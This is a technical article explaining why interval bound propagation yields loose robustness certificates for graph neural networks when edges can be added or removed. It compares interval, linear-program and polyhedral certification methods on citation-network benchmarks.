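# Why interval bounds give loose robustness certificates for edge changes in graph neural networks

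## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and what a certificate proves

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers, called features, for each node. In node classification, the network assigns a class to each node. For example, it might predict the subject area of scientific papers, where each node is a paper, its features record which words it contains, and the edges are citations. In graph classification, the network assigns one class to a whole graph, such as a molecule.

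The edges carry much of the information. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), a graph convolutional network (GCN) reached a mean accuracy of 81.5% on the citation network Cora, while an ordinary neural network that used only the features reached 55.1%. An attacker who can add or remove edges can therefore harm the predictions. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, found that changing a single edge can alter the predicted class of up to 11% of the nodes. Ignoring the edges would remove this danger, as Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, but it would also remove most of the reason for using a GNN.

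A robustness certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every graph the adversary may produce. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) stress in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that failing to find an attack does not imply robustness; a better attack may turn up later.

Interval propagation is among the certification methods that need the least compute. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. It can work well when features change slightly, but it often proves nothing when edges may be added or removed. The usual explanation is that the interval for an unknown edge covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Testing that explanation requires knowing where edges enter the computation and what a certificate has to prove.

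### One layer of message passing

Write $A_{uv} = 1$ if there is an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, and $A_{uv} = 0$ if there is none. The table of all these entries is the adjacency matrix $A$. Let $h_u$ be the vector of numbers that node $u$ currently holds; at the start these are its features. One layer then computes a new vector for every node $v$:

$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u} A_{uv}\, W h_u + b\Big)$$

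The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The product $W h_u$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and $A_{uv}$ determines whether it is included in the sum. Textbooks usually sum over only the existing neighbours of $v$, so $A$ does not appear in the formula. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, sum over all nodes because any node might become a neighbour when edges can change. In most networks, a node's new vector also includes a share of its old one. After the last layer, which usually omits the ReLU, each node has one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

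Summing is only one way to combine the incoming vectors. The table gives the four common ways, with an example in which each vector is a single number and $v$ has three neighbours with values 2, 4 and 9. For the GCN, $\tilde A$ is $A$ with an edge from every node to itself, and $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one. In the GCN example, $v$ has value 0 and each of its neighbours also has three neighbours.

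| Aggregation | What node $v$ receives | Neighbours 2, 4, 9 | Without the edge from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_u A_{uv} h_u$ | 15 | 6 |
| Mean | $\sum_u A_{uv} h_u \,/\, \sum_u A_{uv}$ | 5 | 3 |
| Max | largest $h_u$ with $A_{uv}=1$ | 9 | 4 |
| GCN | $\sum_u \tilde A_{uv} h_u / \sqrt{d_u d_v}$ | 3.75 | 1.73 |

Under sum aggregation, deleting an edge removes one message and leaves the others unchanged. Under the mean, the weights of the two surviving messages rise from 1/3 to 1/2. In the GCN they rise from 0.25 to about 0.29, and the node that lost its edge to $v$ also has one neighbour fewer, so its messages to its other neighbours gain weight too. Because of this degree normalization, one edge change alters matrix entries that the attacker did not change directly.

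The same edit can also be harmless under one aggregation and damaging under another. Deleting the edge from the neighbour that holds 2 leaves the maximum at 9. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) compares aggregations by which graphs each can tell apart, but the comparison also applies to edge attacks. If a node's only neighbours are two identical ones and an attacker adds a third copy, the sum changes but the mean and maximum do not.

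Stacking layers brings out a difference between features and edges. *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) gives the two-layer GCN in one line. With $\hat A$ for the normalized adjacency matrix, $X$ for the features and $W_1$, $W_2$ for the weights of the two layers, it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\big)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. The features $X$ occur once, at the input. The matrix $\hat A$ occurs twice, and in a network with $L$ layers it occurs $L$ times. A changed edge acts on the raw features in the first layer and then acts again, in the second, on vectors that the first change has already shifted. It is the same edge each time, either present in both layers or absent from both.

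If only the features vary, $A$ is constant, and Hojny and colleagues note that a message-passing step then simplifies to a dense layer, the standard building block of ordinary neural networks. Methods for bounding ordinary networks therefore carry over with little change. This simplification does not apply to edge changes, because they "alter the message passing scheme itself" (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020).

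### What the adversary may change

A certificate covers only the changes allowed by its threat model, which specifies exactly what the adversary may change. Two threat models are common for features. Liu and colleagues give every feature of every node its own lower and upper limit, which suits slightly noisy measurements but not binary features, since these can only flip between 0 and 1. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) therefore limits the number of flips to at most $q$ per node and at most $Q$ over all nodes that can influence the target. In the paper's experiments, $q$ was 1% of the features, or about 28 flips per node on Cora-ML, which has 2,879 features.

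Edges resemble the second case, as an edge cannot half exist. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, hand the attacker a set $F$ of "fragile" edges, here called unknown edges: pairs of nodes for which the attacker decides whether the edge exists. Two budgets limit the damage. If $E$ is the original set of edges and $\tilde E$ the altered one, the global budget $\Delta$ demands

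$$|E \setminus \tilde E| + |\tilde E \setminus E| \le \Delta,$$

that is, deletions plus additions may not exceed $\Delta$. The local budget demands the same at each node separately. Papers differ on which end of a directed edge pays: Bojchevski and Günnemann charge the node where the edge starts, while Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, charge the node where it arrives. Equal budgets in two papers need not describe equal attackers.

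Setting $F = E$ allows only deletion, while letting $F$ contain every pair of nodes also allows addition. In a network with $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ steps, so only nodes within that distance of the target matter. Deletion can only shrink this neighbourhood, but a single added edge can connect the target to a node anywhere in the graph. For this reason, Hojny and colleagues consider only deletion on citation networks of around 3,000 nodes, and allow both kinds of change only for graph classification, where the graphs are small. The two standard collections of such graphs, MUTAG and ENZYMES, average 17.9 and 32.6 nodes per graph, respectively.

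Zügner and Günnemann (2020) point out that a certificate that considers only edge deletions can also cover edges an attacker has already inserted. In that case, the unknown clean graph is among those reachable by deleting edges from the corrupted graph. If all the graphs reachable within the deletion budget yield the same prediction, then insertions up to that budget did not change it. The certificate offers no protection against edges inserted later.

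*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) uses "edge perturbation" to mean a small change in the numbers attached to an edge, with the edge itself left in place. Its finding that such perturbations have minimal effect on verified robustness therefore does not apply to attacks that add or remove edges.

All these threat models concern test-time attacks, in which the adversary alters the input graph after training and the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the adversary alters edges or labels before training, so the weights depend on the attack. Gosch and colleagues see significant advances in certificates against test-time attacks but regard certified robustness of GNNs to poisoning as largely underexplored. The distinction is easy to overlook on the usual citation benchmarks, because one graph serves for both training and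 prediction. A test-time certificate on these benchmarks does not cover how the same edge changes would have affected the weights if made before training.

### The worst-case margin

Let $y$ be the class that the network predicts for a node and $c$ a rival class, with scores $f_y$ and $f_c$. The margin is $f_y - f_c$. The adversary wants to push it below zero, so the quantity of interest is the smallest margin over all admissible graphs:

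$$m(y, c) = \min_{\tilde G \text{ admissible}} \; f_y(\tilde G) - f_c(\tilde G)$$

If $m(y,c)$ is positive for every rival class $c$, no admissible change can alter the prediction. Cora has seven classes, so certifying a node involves six such minimization problems.

A positive lower bound on $m$ is enough to certify a prediction. Relaxations give a lower bound by replacing the set of admissible graphs, or the network itself, with something easier to analyse that contains every true possibility, and taking the worst case there. If the true worst-case margin is 0.7, a lower bound of 0.3 is loose but still certifies the prediction. A lower bound of −2 certifies nothing. The bound could also be −2 if the true worst-case margin were −0.4, in which case an attack exists, so the bound alone does not show whether the prediction is robust.

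There are, then, three situations to keep separate:

- The prediction can change, because some admissible graph has a negative margin.
- The prediction is safe, but the bound is too loose to show it.
- The prediction is safe and the bound shows it. Only here is there a certificate.

A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an admissible change could alter, and complete if it also certifies every prediction that no admissible change could alter. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a procedure that never certifies anything is sound. Such a procedure is the extreme case of vacuous bounds, which lie so far beyond the true worst case that almost no prediction receives a certificate. Liu and colleagues call a method exact when it is both sound and complete, and point out that an incomplete method can end without a conclusion. Lu and colleagues allow for this in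 their tool, whose fast test reports that an attack exists, that no attack exists, or that the answer is unknown.

Distinguishing predictions that can change from those that merely lack a proof requires an actual attack as well as a bound. Zügner and Günnemann computed both in their 2019 work on feature flips. They used the solution of the relaxed problem to choose a concrete set of flips, then tested those flips on the exact network, where a negative margin proves that the prediction can change. With $Q = 12$ and ordinary training, they certified 54% of the nodes on Cora-ML and found successful attacks on about a quarter, leaving roughly a fifth undecided. On Citeseer, another citation network, they certified only 17%.

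In that last result, the certified share was low because the network was fragile. Attacks succeeded on two thirds of the Citeseer nodes, so even a perfect method could have certified no more than a third, and the bound left only about one node in six undecided. For edge changes too, a small certified share shows that interval bounds are loose only if other evidence, such as an exact method or a tighter bound, shows that many of the uncertified predictions were safe.

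### Counting the reachable graphs

Checking every admissible graph one by one would be sound and complete. With $|F|$ unknown edges and no budget there are $2^{|F|}$ graphs to check. For 1,000 unknown edges that is $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits. A budget of 2 reduces it drastically, to the original graph, 1,000 graphs with one change and 499,500 with two:

$$1 + 1{,}000 + \binom{1000}{2} = 500{,}501$$

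A computer can run a small network half a million times, so enumeration is slow but feasible at the smallest budgets. It fails at larger budgets because the number of graphs grows so quickly, reaching about 8.3 trillion at a budget of 5. Allowing edge additions as well as deletions increases the number further. Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 directed edges, so two deletions can produce about 14.7 million graphs, while two changes of either kind can produce about 27 trillion.

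Exact verification can be tractable even when the number of possible graphs is huge. For a family of models whose predictions depend linearly on PageRank, a measure of how often a random walk visits each node, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute the exact worst case in polynomial time as long as there are only local budgets. For message-passing networks, exact verification is provably hard. Lu and colleagues describe it as NP-complete even for a fixed network. More precisely, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, and the complementary problem of deciding whether the prediction is robust is coNP-complete.

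The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some subset of the positive integers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ adds up to exactly a target $t$. It uses a graph in which one central node has $n+1$ neighbours, $n$ of them holding the integers $s_i$ and the last holding $-t$. The attacker may delete up to $n$ edges. A fixed two-layer network adds up the values that still reach the central node and takes the absolute value of the sum, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = |a|$. The result is the score of one class, and the other class has a constant score of 1/2. Since all the values are integers, the prediction flips only if the remaining ones sum to zero. The attacker cannot delete all $n+1$ edges, so this happens only if the attacker keeps $-t$ together with a subset that adds up to $t$, which means that finding the attack requires solving the subset-sum problem.

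The construction works with one fixed network for sum aggregation and, after rescaling the numbers, for the mean. For max aggregation, the network has to grow with the instance. The result is about the worst case, so exact methods may still be fast on many real graphs. But unless P = NP, no sound method that always finishes in polynomial time can be complete, so any such method must leave some safe predictions without a certificate.

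## How interval bounds certify predictions under feature noise

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard description of interval propagation, written for image classifiers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still uses the same rule.

### From one layer to the next

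Suppose every entry of a vector $h$ lies between a lower limit $\underline h$ and an upper limit $\overline h$, and the next layer computes $z = Wh + b$. The smallest possible $z$ takes each input at its lower limit where the weight is positive and at its upper limit where the weight is negative. Let $W^+$ contain the positive weights and $W^-$ the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, so that $W = W^+ - W^-$. Then

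$$\underline z = W^+\underline h - W^-\overline h + b, \qquad \overline z = W^+\overline h - W^-\underline h + b.$$

If $z = 2a - 3c$, with $a$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $c$ between 0.4 and 0.6, then the lower limit of $z$ is $2 \cdot 0.9 - 3 \cdot 0.6 = 0$ and the upper limit is $2 \cdot 1.1 - 3 \cdot 0.4 = 1$. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the interval after ReLU. For example, $[-0.5, 0.3]$ becomes $[0, 0.3]$. These intervals are the input to the next layer, and the procedure repeats until the output layer. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

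Subtracting the two formulas gives the width of the new interval:

$$\overline z - \underline z = |W|\,(\overline h - \underline h),$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. Positive and negative weights both widen the interval.

When the edges are fixed, a message-passing layer follows the same rule. Let $a_{uv}$ be the weight that the aggregation gives to the message from node $u$ to node $v$, or 0 if there is no edge. Before the ReLU, node $v$ holds

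$$z_v = \sum_u a_{uv}\, W h_u + b.$$

If the vectors of all nodes are stacked into one long vector, entry $j$ of $z_v$ is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, in which entry $i$ of $h_u$ has the known coefficient $a_{uv}W_{ji}$. This is an ordinary linear layer with many zero coefficients. Because $a_{uv}$ is never negative, the weighted sum of the neighbours' lower limits is the lower limit of the aggregate, and the same holds for the upper limits.

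### How the width depends on the noise

Suppose each feature may deviate from its recorded value by at most $\varepsilon$. Each layer multiplies the largest possible deviation by $|W|$ and by the message weights, and ReLU cannot move two numbers further apart. In the last layer, the margin between classes $y$ and $c$ has the weights $w_y - w_c$. After $L$ layers, both limits on the margin therefore lie within $\varepsilon K$ of its unperturbed value, with

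$$K = k_v\,|w_y - w_c|^{\top}\,|W_{L-1}|\cdots|W_1|\,\mathbf 1.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $k_v$ is the sum of the products of message weights along all $L$-step paths that end at $v$. Under mean aggregation, $k_v$ is 1, so averaging does not amplify noise. Under sum aggregation, $k_v$ is the number of these paths, which can be large in a dense graph.

The interval for the margin is thus at most $2\varepsilon K$ wide, and since $K$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, the width goes to zero with the noise. If the unperturbed margin is $m_0 > 0$, interval propagation certifies the prediction whenever $\varepsilon < m_0/K$. A large $K$ makes this threshold small, but it is always positive, so every prediction that is not an exact tie can be certified if the noise is small enough.

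Suppose a node sums three neighbours of value 1, each with noise of up to 0.1. The sum $s$ then lies in $[2.7, 3.3]$. If the margin is $s - 2$, it lies in $[0.7, 1.3]$, which certifies the prediction because the margin stays positive. Here $K = 3$ and $m_0 = 1$, so the certificate holds for any noise below 1/3. No certificate could hold for more noise, because at noise 1/3 all three neighbours can fall to 2/3 together and bring the margin to zero.

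Whether a prediction is certified can depend on how the last layer is bounded. The same margin could come from two scores, $f_y = 5s$ and $f_c = 4s + 2$. Bounded separately, they lie in $[13.5, 16.5]$ and $[12.8, 15.2]$, so the lower limit on the margin is $13.5 - 15.2 = -1.7$ and the prediction is not certified. The margin can't actually be that low, because $s$ would have to be 2.7 and 3.3 at once. Gowal and colleagues subtract the weights of the two classes before computing the bound, which gives $s - 2$ and the lower limit 0.7 again.

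### Binary features and the flip budget

Binary features, such as the word lists of the citation networks, are a harder case because every flip crosses the whole range from 0 to 1. The usual explanation for why interval bounds fail on edges should apply here too.

Interval bounds do apply if every feature is given the interval $[0, 1]$. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*, note that this box "contains all possible inputs". It therefore includes attacks that change every feature of every node in the neighbourhood, and almost no prediction could stay the same under all of them. They instead start the intervals at the output of the first layer, where the limit on the number of feature flips can narrow them.

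In the first layer, flipping feature $i$ of node $u$ changes unit $j$ of node $v$ by exactly

$$a_{uv} W_{ji}\ \text{ if the feature was 0}, \qquad -a_{uv} W_{ji}\ \text{ if it was 1}.$$

The message weight and the learned weight are both known, and the effects of several flips add up. With a budget of $q$ flips, the upper limit is therefore the unperturbed value plus the $q$ largest increases, and the lower limit is the unperturbed value minus the $q$ largest decreases. In the paper's example, a unit has the value 0.1 and a single flip can change it by −0.6 to +0.2, so a budget of one flip gives the interval $[-0.5, 0.3]$.

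Zügner and Günnemann already used this idea in 2019, with a limit of $q$ flips at each node and $Q$ in total. For each neighbour, they take the $q$ largest effects and multiply them by the message weight. They then pool the results from all neighbours and add up the $Q$ largest. They prove that no tighter bounds are possible for the unit. One can likewise compute bounds for edge attacks by adding up the largest few edge changes.

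A budget on feature flips can tighten the bounds considerably. For a unit with 1,000 features that are all 0, half with weight 0.01 and half with weight −0.01, letting every feature vary over $[0,1]$ gives the interval $[-5, 5]$. A budget of 12 flips narrows this to $[-0.12, 0.12]$, because at most 12 features can change, though each can still range over all of $[0,1]$. In a GCN, the message weights further shrink the effect of flips at neighbouring nodes.

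The number of flips times the size of the largest effect now replaces the $\varepsilon$ used for continuous noise. Unlike $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small, the budget cannot go below one flip, so a prediction that a single flip can overturn is not robust.

### Propagating the intervals through a GCN

After the first layer, Liu, Peng and colleagues use ordinary interval propagation. They aggregate the limits over the neighbours, apply the positive and negative weights and then ReLU, and in the last layer subtract one class's weights from the other's. They use matrix operations to process all nodes together. They also tried a first step that needs less computation, which multiplies the single largest change by $q$ instead of adding up the $q$ largest.

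The table shows the largest budget at which each method could certify a node, averaged over all nodes. For a fair comparison, the paper set the local and global budgets of the 2019 method to the same value. The times are for certifying all nodes.

| Citation network | 2019 method | Intervals, $q$ largest | Intervals, $q$ × largest | Time, 2019 method | Time, intervals with $q$ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
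| Cora-ML | 16.82 | 7.26 | 6.34 | 24.4 s | under 1 s |
| Citeseer | 6.75 | 3.79 | 3.35 | 16.5 s | 1 s |
| PubMed | 9.65 | 5.78 | 5.10 | 89.7 s | 6 s |

The intervals are roughly 15 to 24 times faster than the other method but certify only about half the budget. At small budgets both methods certify almost the same number of nodes, and the gap widens as the budget grows. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the intervals treating each hidden unit independently. This is plausible, because the upper limit of one unit may be based on the attacker flipping one set of words, and the lower limit of another on the attacker flipping a different set. Each set is within the budget, but together they may exceed it.

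### What the intervals forget

Interval bounds can also be loose under continuous noise. Let two hidden units both equal an input $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and let the margin be $h_1 - h_2 + 0.1$. The margin is always 0.1, but interval propagation keeps only the range $[0.9, 1.1]$ for each unit, so its lower bound on the margin is $0.9 - 1.1 + 0.1 = -0.1$. Subtracting the class weights first does not help here, because the last layer already receives a separate interval for each unit.

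*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how much precision interval propagation loses in networks without ReLU. For two layers, the exact interval has radius $|W_2W_1|\varepsilon$, while interval propagation gives $|W_2||W_1|\varepsilon$. Interval propagation takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so contributions with opposite signs can no longer cancel as they do in the exact formula. The paper also has a small example with ReLU where the true worst-case margin is 0.3 and the interval bound is −0.6.

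A two-layer GCN without ReLU computes $\hat A^2 X W_1 W_2$. Since $\hat A$ has no negative entries, the graph multiplies the exact radius and the interval radius in the formula by the same factor. With fixed edges, all the looseness therefore comes from the learned weights rather than from aggregating over neighbours. With ReLU, aggregation can add some looseness, because different neighbours may have different units switched off.

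How much the weights loosen the bounds depends on the network. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the interval radius, and prove that in linear networks with random initial weights it falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Requiring a tightness of 1, where the interval bounds are exact, severely restricts the weights. If two layers have no zero weights and their product is a 32-by-32 matrix, only 63 of the 1,024 signs in that product can be chosen freely.

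Training against the interval bound pushes the weights in that direction. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with noise of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They reduced the share of images without a verified correct prediction from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. The 8.05% came from a largely exact solver, so it measures the trained network's robustness rather than the tightness of the intervals. Mao and colleagues found that such training makes the intervals almost exact but lowers accuracy somewhat, while training without interval bounds barely changes their tightness.

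### Intervals inside a linear program

The 2019 method is more precise because it uses intervals only as an intermediate step. Zügner and Günnemann set up one optimization problem in which the attacker chooses the features once and all hidden units depend on that choice. Everything in the problem is linear except ReLU, and this is where the intervals are needed. If a unit's input $z$ is certain to be positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is certain to be negative, the output is 0. If the limits are $R < 0 < S$, the method allows any output $h$ that satisfies

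$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(z - R)}{S - R}.$$

These conditions describe a triangle around the true function. With $R = -1$ and $S = 3$, an input of 0 may produce any output up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Tighter intervals make the triangle smaller.

The problem also relaxes the features, so each may take any value in $[0, 1]$ and the budget limits the total change instead of the number of flips. This does not weaken the certificate, because the relaxed problem always has a best attack in which every feature is exactly 0 or 1. An attack's total effect is the sum of the effects of its feature changes, so if one flip helps the attacker more than another, using a whole unit of budget on it helps more than splitting the unit between them.

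This result contradicts the simplest form of the usual explanation, that an unknown value between 0 and 1 loosens a bound by itself. A binary feature has the same range as an unknown edge, yet it is certifiable because the budget applies where the change enters the network and the feature is multiplied only by fixed weights there. An unknown edge can multiply values that are themselves uncertain.

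Solving a linear program for every node would be slow, so Zügner and Günnemann use its dual, a second problem in which any permitted values of the variables give a valid lower bound on the margin. Using fixed default values takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. On Cora-ML, this lowers the average certified budget by only 0.54 flips compared with optimizing the values.

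The dual also makes robust training possible. The method penalizes the network whenever the lower bound on a node's margin falls below a target. The target is higher for nodes with known labels than for the others, whose predictions may be wrong. The table gives results for $Q = 12$, with accuracy measured on nodes whose labels training did not use.

| Citation network | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
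|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

Robust training must have made many fragile Citeseer predictions safe, because at most a third were safe before it. Tighter bounds alone cannot explain this improvement.

These experiments used GCNs with a single hidden layer. The bounds for that layer come directly from counting the largest flips the budget allows, so no intervals were propagated through later layers. The good results support this counting method and the linear program, but they do not show that intervals stay tight over many layers.

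### Keeping linear relations to the features

Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, instead store a lower and an upper bound for each hidden value as linear expressions in the input features. These inequalities describe a polyhedron, which gives the method its name. In the example with two equal hidden units, the method records both as $x$, so the margin becomes $x - x + 0.1 = 0.1$.

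Aggregation and multiplication by weights preserve these expressions exactly, because both are linear when the edges are fixed. Only ReLU requires an approximation. For a unit whose sign is uncertain, the method keeps the upper side of the triangle and one of its two lower sides, whichever gives the smaller area. It gets the limits $R$ and $S$ from interval propagation. The final lower bound on the margin is a single linear expression in the features. The method then applies the flips that reduce this expression most, within local and global budgets that apply once to the whole network.

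The paper illustrates the gain with a graph of two nodes and a budget of one flip. The hidden value $p$ lies in $[0.5, 1]$ and $r$ lies in $[1, 2]$, and the scores are $p + r$ for the predicted class and $r$ for its rival. Intervals can certify this example if the class weights are subtracted first, as Liu, Peng and colleagues do, because the margin is then $p$, which is at least 0.5. Chen and colleagues instead bound the scores separately, which gives a lower bound of $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ on the margin, and conclude that intervals cannot certify this case.

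The experiments are better evidence. They use the GCNs that Zügner and Günnemann trained, and the table gives the share of nodes each method certifies.

| Citation network | Flips allowed in total | Intervals | 2019 linear program | Polyhedra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 86.38% | 93.69% | 93.69% |
| Cora | 10 | 13.72% | 55.03% | 55.16% |
| Cora | 20 | 1.27% | 26.61% | 27.15% |
| Citeseer | 1 | 75.75% | 86.90% | 86.96% |
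| Citeseer | 10 | 2.14% | 21.38% | 21.56% |
| PubMed | 1 | 73.65% | 84.97% | 85.32% |
| PubMed | 10 | 2.23% | 12.94% | 13.60% |

With one feature flip, interval bounds come within about 12 percentage points of the other methods. With ten flips on Cora, they fail to certify provably safe predictions for at least 41% of all nodes. Interval bounds can therefore become nearly vacuous even when the edges are fixed.

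The polyhedra are only slightly more precise than the linear program, by at most 0.7 percentage points in the table, and their main advantage is speed. The two methods do not certify exactly the same nodes, so running both certifies slightly more nodes than either alone.

Chen and colleagues also found a bug in the 2019 code that weakened its search for attacks. Fixing it left the certified shares unchanged but revealed more predictions that an attacker can change. Summed over budgets up to 50, the undecided share fell by more than a quarter on Cora and by almost half on Citeseer. The 2019 certificates were therefore tighter than the original results suggested.

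GNNV, a more recent tool, follows the same principle using star sets, which also carry linear steps through the network exactly and approximate only ReLU. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, GNNV verified more graphs than CORA (a competing verifier, not the citation network) on every graph-classification benchmark. The paper leaves changes to the graph's structure for future work, as do the papers on the 2019 linear program and the 2020 interval method.

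## What is lost when an edge becomes an interval

The usual argument against interval propagation for edge changes is that it gives loose bounds. An edge either exists or does not, so an unknown edge must get the interval $[0,1]$. A message along that edge can then have any size from zero to its full value. These ranges add up over all possible neighbours, and after a few layers the score intervals are too wide to separate the classes.

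Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, give an example that seems to confirm this. Three nodes form a triangle, and one edge of node 1 is unknown. All features are 1, but those of node 1 may be off by 0.1. The two GCN layers have no ReLU, and their learned weights leave the values unchanged. Ladner and colleagues omitted the interval bounds on the output from their plot because the results of their own method would have been barely visible beside those bounds. Yet their method also starts by giving the unknown edge the range from 0 to 1. They attribute the large intervals to "lost dependencies between all involved variables", which differs from the usual explanation.

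The usual argument contains several separate claims. Examples small enough to check by hand show which of them hold.

### An edge has no small change

Suppose a message lies in the interval $[\underline m, \overline m]$. If its edge is fixed, the receiving node gets a value from that interval. If the edge is unknown, the node may also get 0, so Hojny and colleagues use the interval

$$[\min(0,\underline m),\ \max(0,\overline m)].$$

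A message between 4.9 and 5.1 thus becomes $[0, 5.1]$, and the width grows from 0.2 to 5.1. The increase of 4.9 is the distance between the original interval and zero. A message in $[-1, 2]$ keeps its interval, because that interval already contains 0.

A small drift in an edge weight acts like noise in a feature. If the weight is within 5% of 1 and the message is 5, the node receives between 4.75 and 5.25. A drift of 1% narrows this interval to $[4.95, 5.05]$, and the width goes to zero as the drift does. Small changes like this occur in the power grids studied in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, where the edges are transmission lines and noise can affect electrical properties such as their conductance. The networks for this task add a weighted copy of these properties to the message instead of multiplying the message by them,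 so an error in a line's conductance shifts the message by an amount that does not depend on the message's size.

The first step of the usual argument is therefore correct. With feature noise, every prediction that is not a tie becomes certifiable once the noise is small enough, but an edge change cannot be made arbitrarily small. This makes the intervals wide, but not necessarily loose. If the message is exactly 5, the node receives either 0 or 5, and $[0,5]$ is the narrowest interval that contains both values. Certificates for binary features can also work well, even though a flip crosses the feature's whole range.

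### Fractional edges cost nothing in a single sum

Zügner and Günnemann call replacing $\{0,1\}$ by the interval $[0,1]$ the naive solution. The interval also contains values such as 0.5, which no graph can have, but these extra values do not loosen the bounds on a single output of one sum layer.

To prove this, let $F_v$ be the set of nodes whose edge to $v$ is unknown, and let $m_u$ be the message from node $u$. The constant $c$ contains the bias and all messages along fixed edges. Before the ReLU, node $v$ then holds

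$$z(a) = c + \sum_{u \in F_v} a_u m_u .$$

Suppose some choice of fractional edges makes $z$ as small as possible. Pick one fractional edge and hold the others still. As a function of that edge alone, $z$ is a straight line, and a straight line over $[0,1]$ is lowest at one of its ends. Moving the edge to that end cannot increase $z$. Repeating this for every other fractional edge leads to a real graph whose value is at least as low, so

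$$\min_{a_u \in [0,1]} z(a) \;=\; \min_{a_u \in \{0,1\}} z(a) \;=\; c + \sum_{u \in F_v} \min(0, m_u).$$

The right-hand side is the lower interval bound. An attacker with no limit on edge changes can reach it by including every edge that carries a negative message and leaving out every edge that carries a positive one. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the upper bound. Applying a ReLU after the sum doesn't change this, because ReLU preserves order.

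The proof only requires the expression to be linear in each edge variable separately, so it also covers products of different edges, such as $a_1a_2$ for a path along two unknown edges. The mean also takes its extremes at the endpoints. If the $D$ other messages add up to $S$, the mean is $(S + am)/(D + a)$, which only moves towards $m$ as $a$ rises from 0 to 1.

The square roots in a GCN can cause a small loss when edges are allowed to be fractional. Take a directed graph and a node of value 0 with one fixed neighbour and one possible neighbour, whose edge has weight $a$ between 0 and 1. Counting the node itself, its degree is $2 + a$. Suppose the fixed neighbour contributes 4.5 and the possible one contributes $a$, both before the final division by $\sqrt{2+a}$. The result is 3.182 without the edge, 3.175 with it and 3.162 with half of it. Half an edge gives a value less than half a percent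 below the lower of the two real graphs, so fractional edges alone cannot explain vacuous bounds.

### The box contains attacks beyond the budget

Suppose a node sums its neighbours' values. It has three neighbours of value 1, so the sum is 3, and 1,000 other nodes of value −1 could become its neighbours. Each deletion or addition can lower the sum by 1, so with a budget of two changes the true worst case is 1. The interval bound is −1,000, because it allows all three deletions and all 1,000 additions at once.

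A real graph attains −1,000, so fractional edges don't cause this gap. To produce that graph, the attacker removes all three original edges and adds all 1,000 new ones, which takes 1,003 changes. The interval bound is therefore exact for an attacker with an unlimited budget. If another 1,000 nodes of value −1 join the graph, the bound falls to −2,000, but the true worst case within the budget stays at 1.

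Other aggregations limit the damage. Lu and colleagues give interval rules for the maximum and for the mean, and their rule for the mean never produces an average outside the range of the values that enter it. In the same example, these rules give the following lower bounds:

| Aggregation | Original value | True worst case, two changes | Interval bound without a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 1 | −1,000 |
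| Mean | 1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Max | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For the mean, the attacker's best choice is to add two neighbours of value −1, which gives $(3-2)/5 = 0.2$. For the maximum, two deletions still leave one neighbour of value 1. The interval bounds for mean and max do not grow with the number of possible neighbours, but they are still negative when the true worst-case values are positive.

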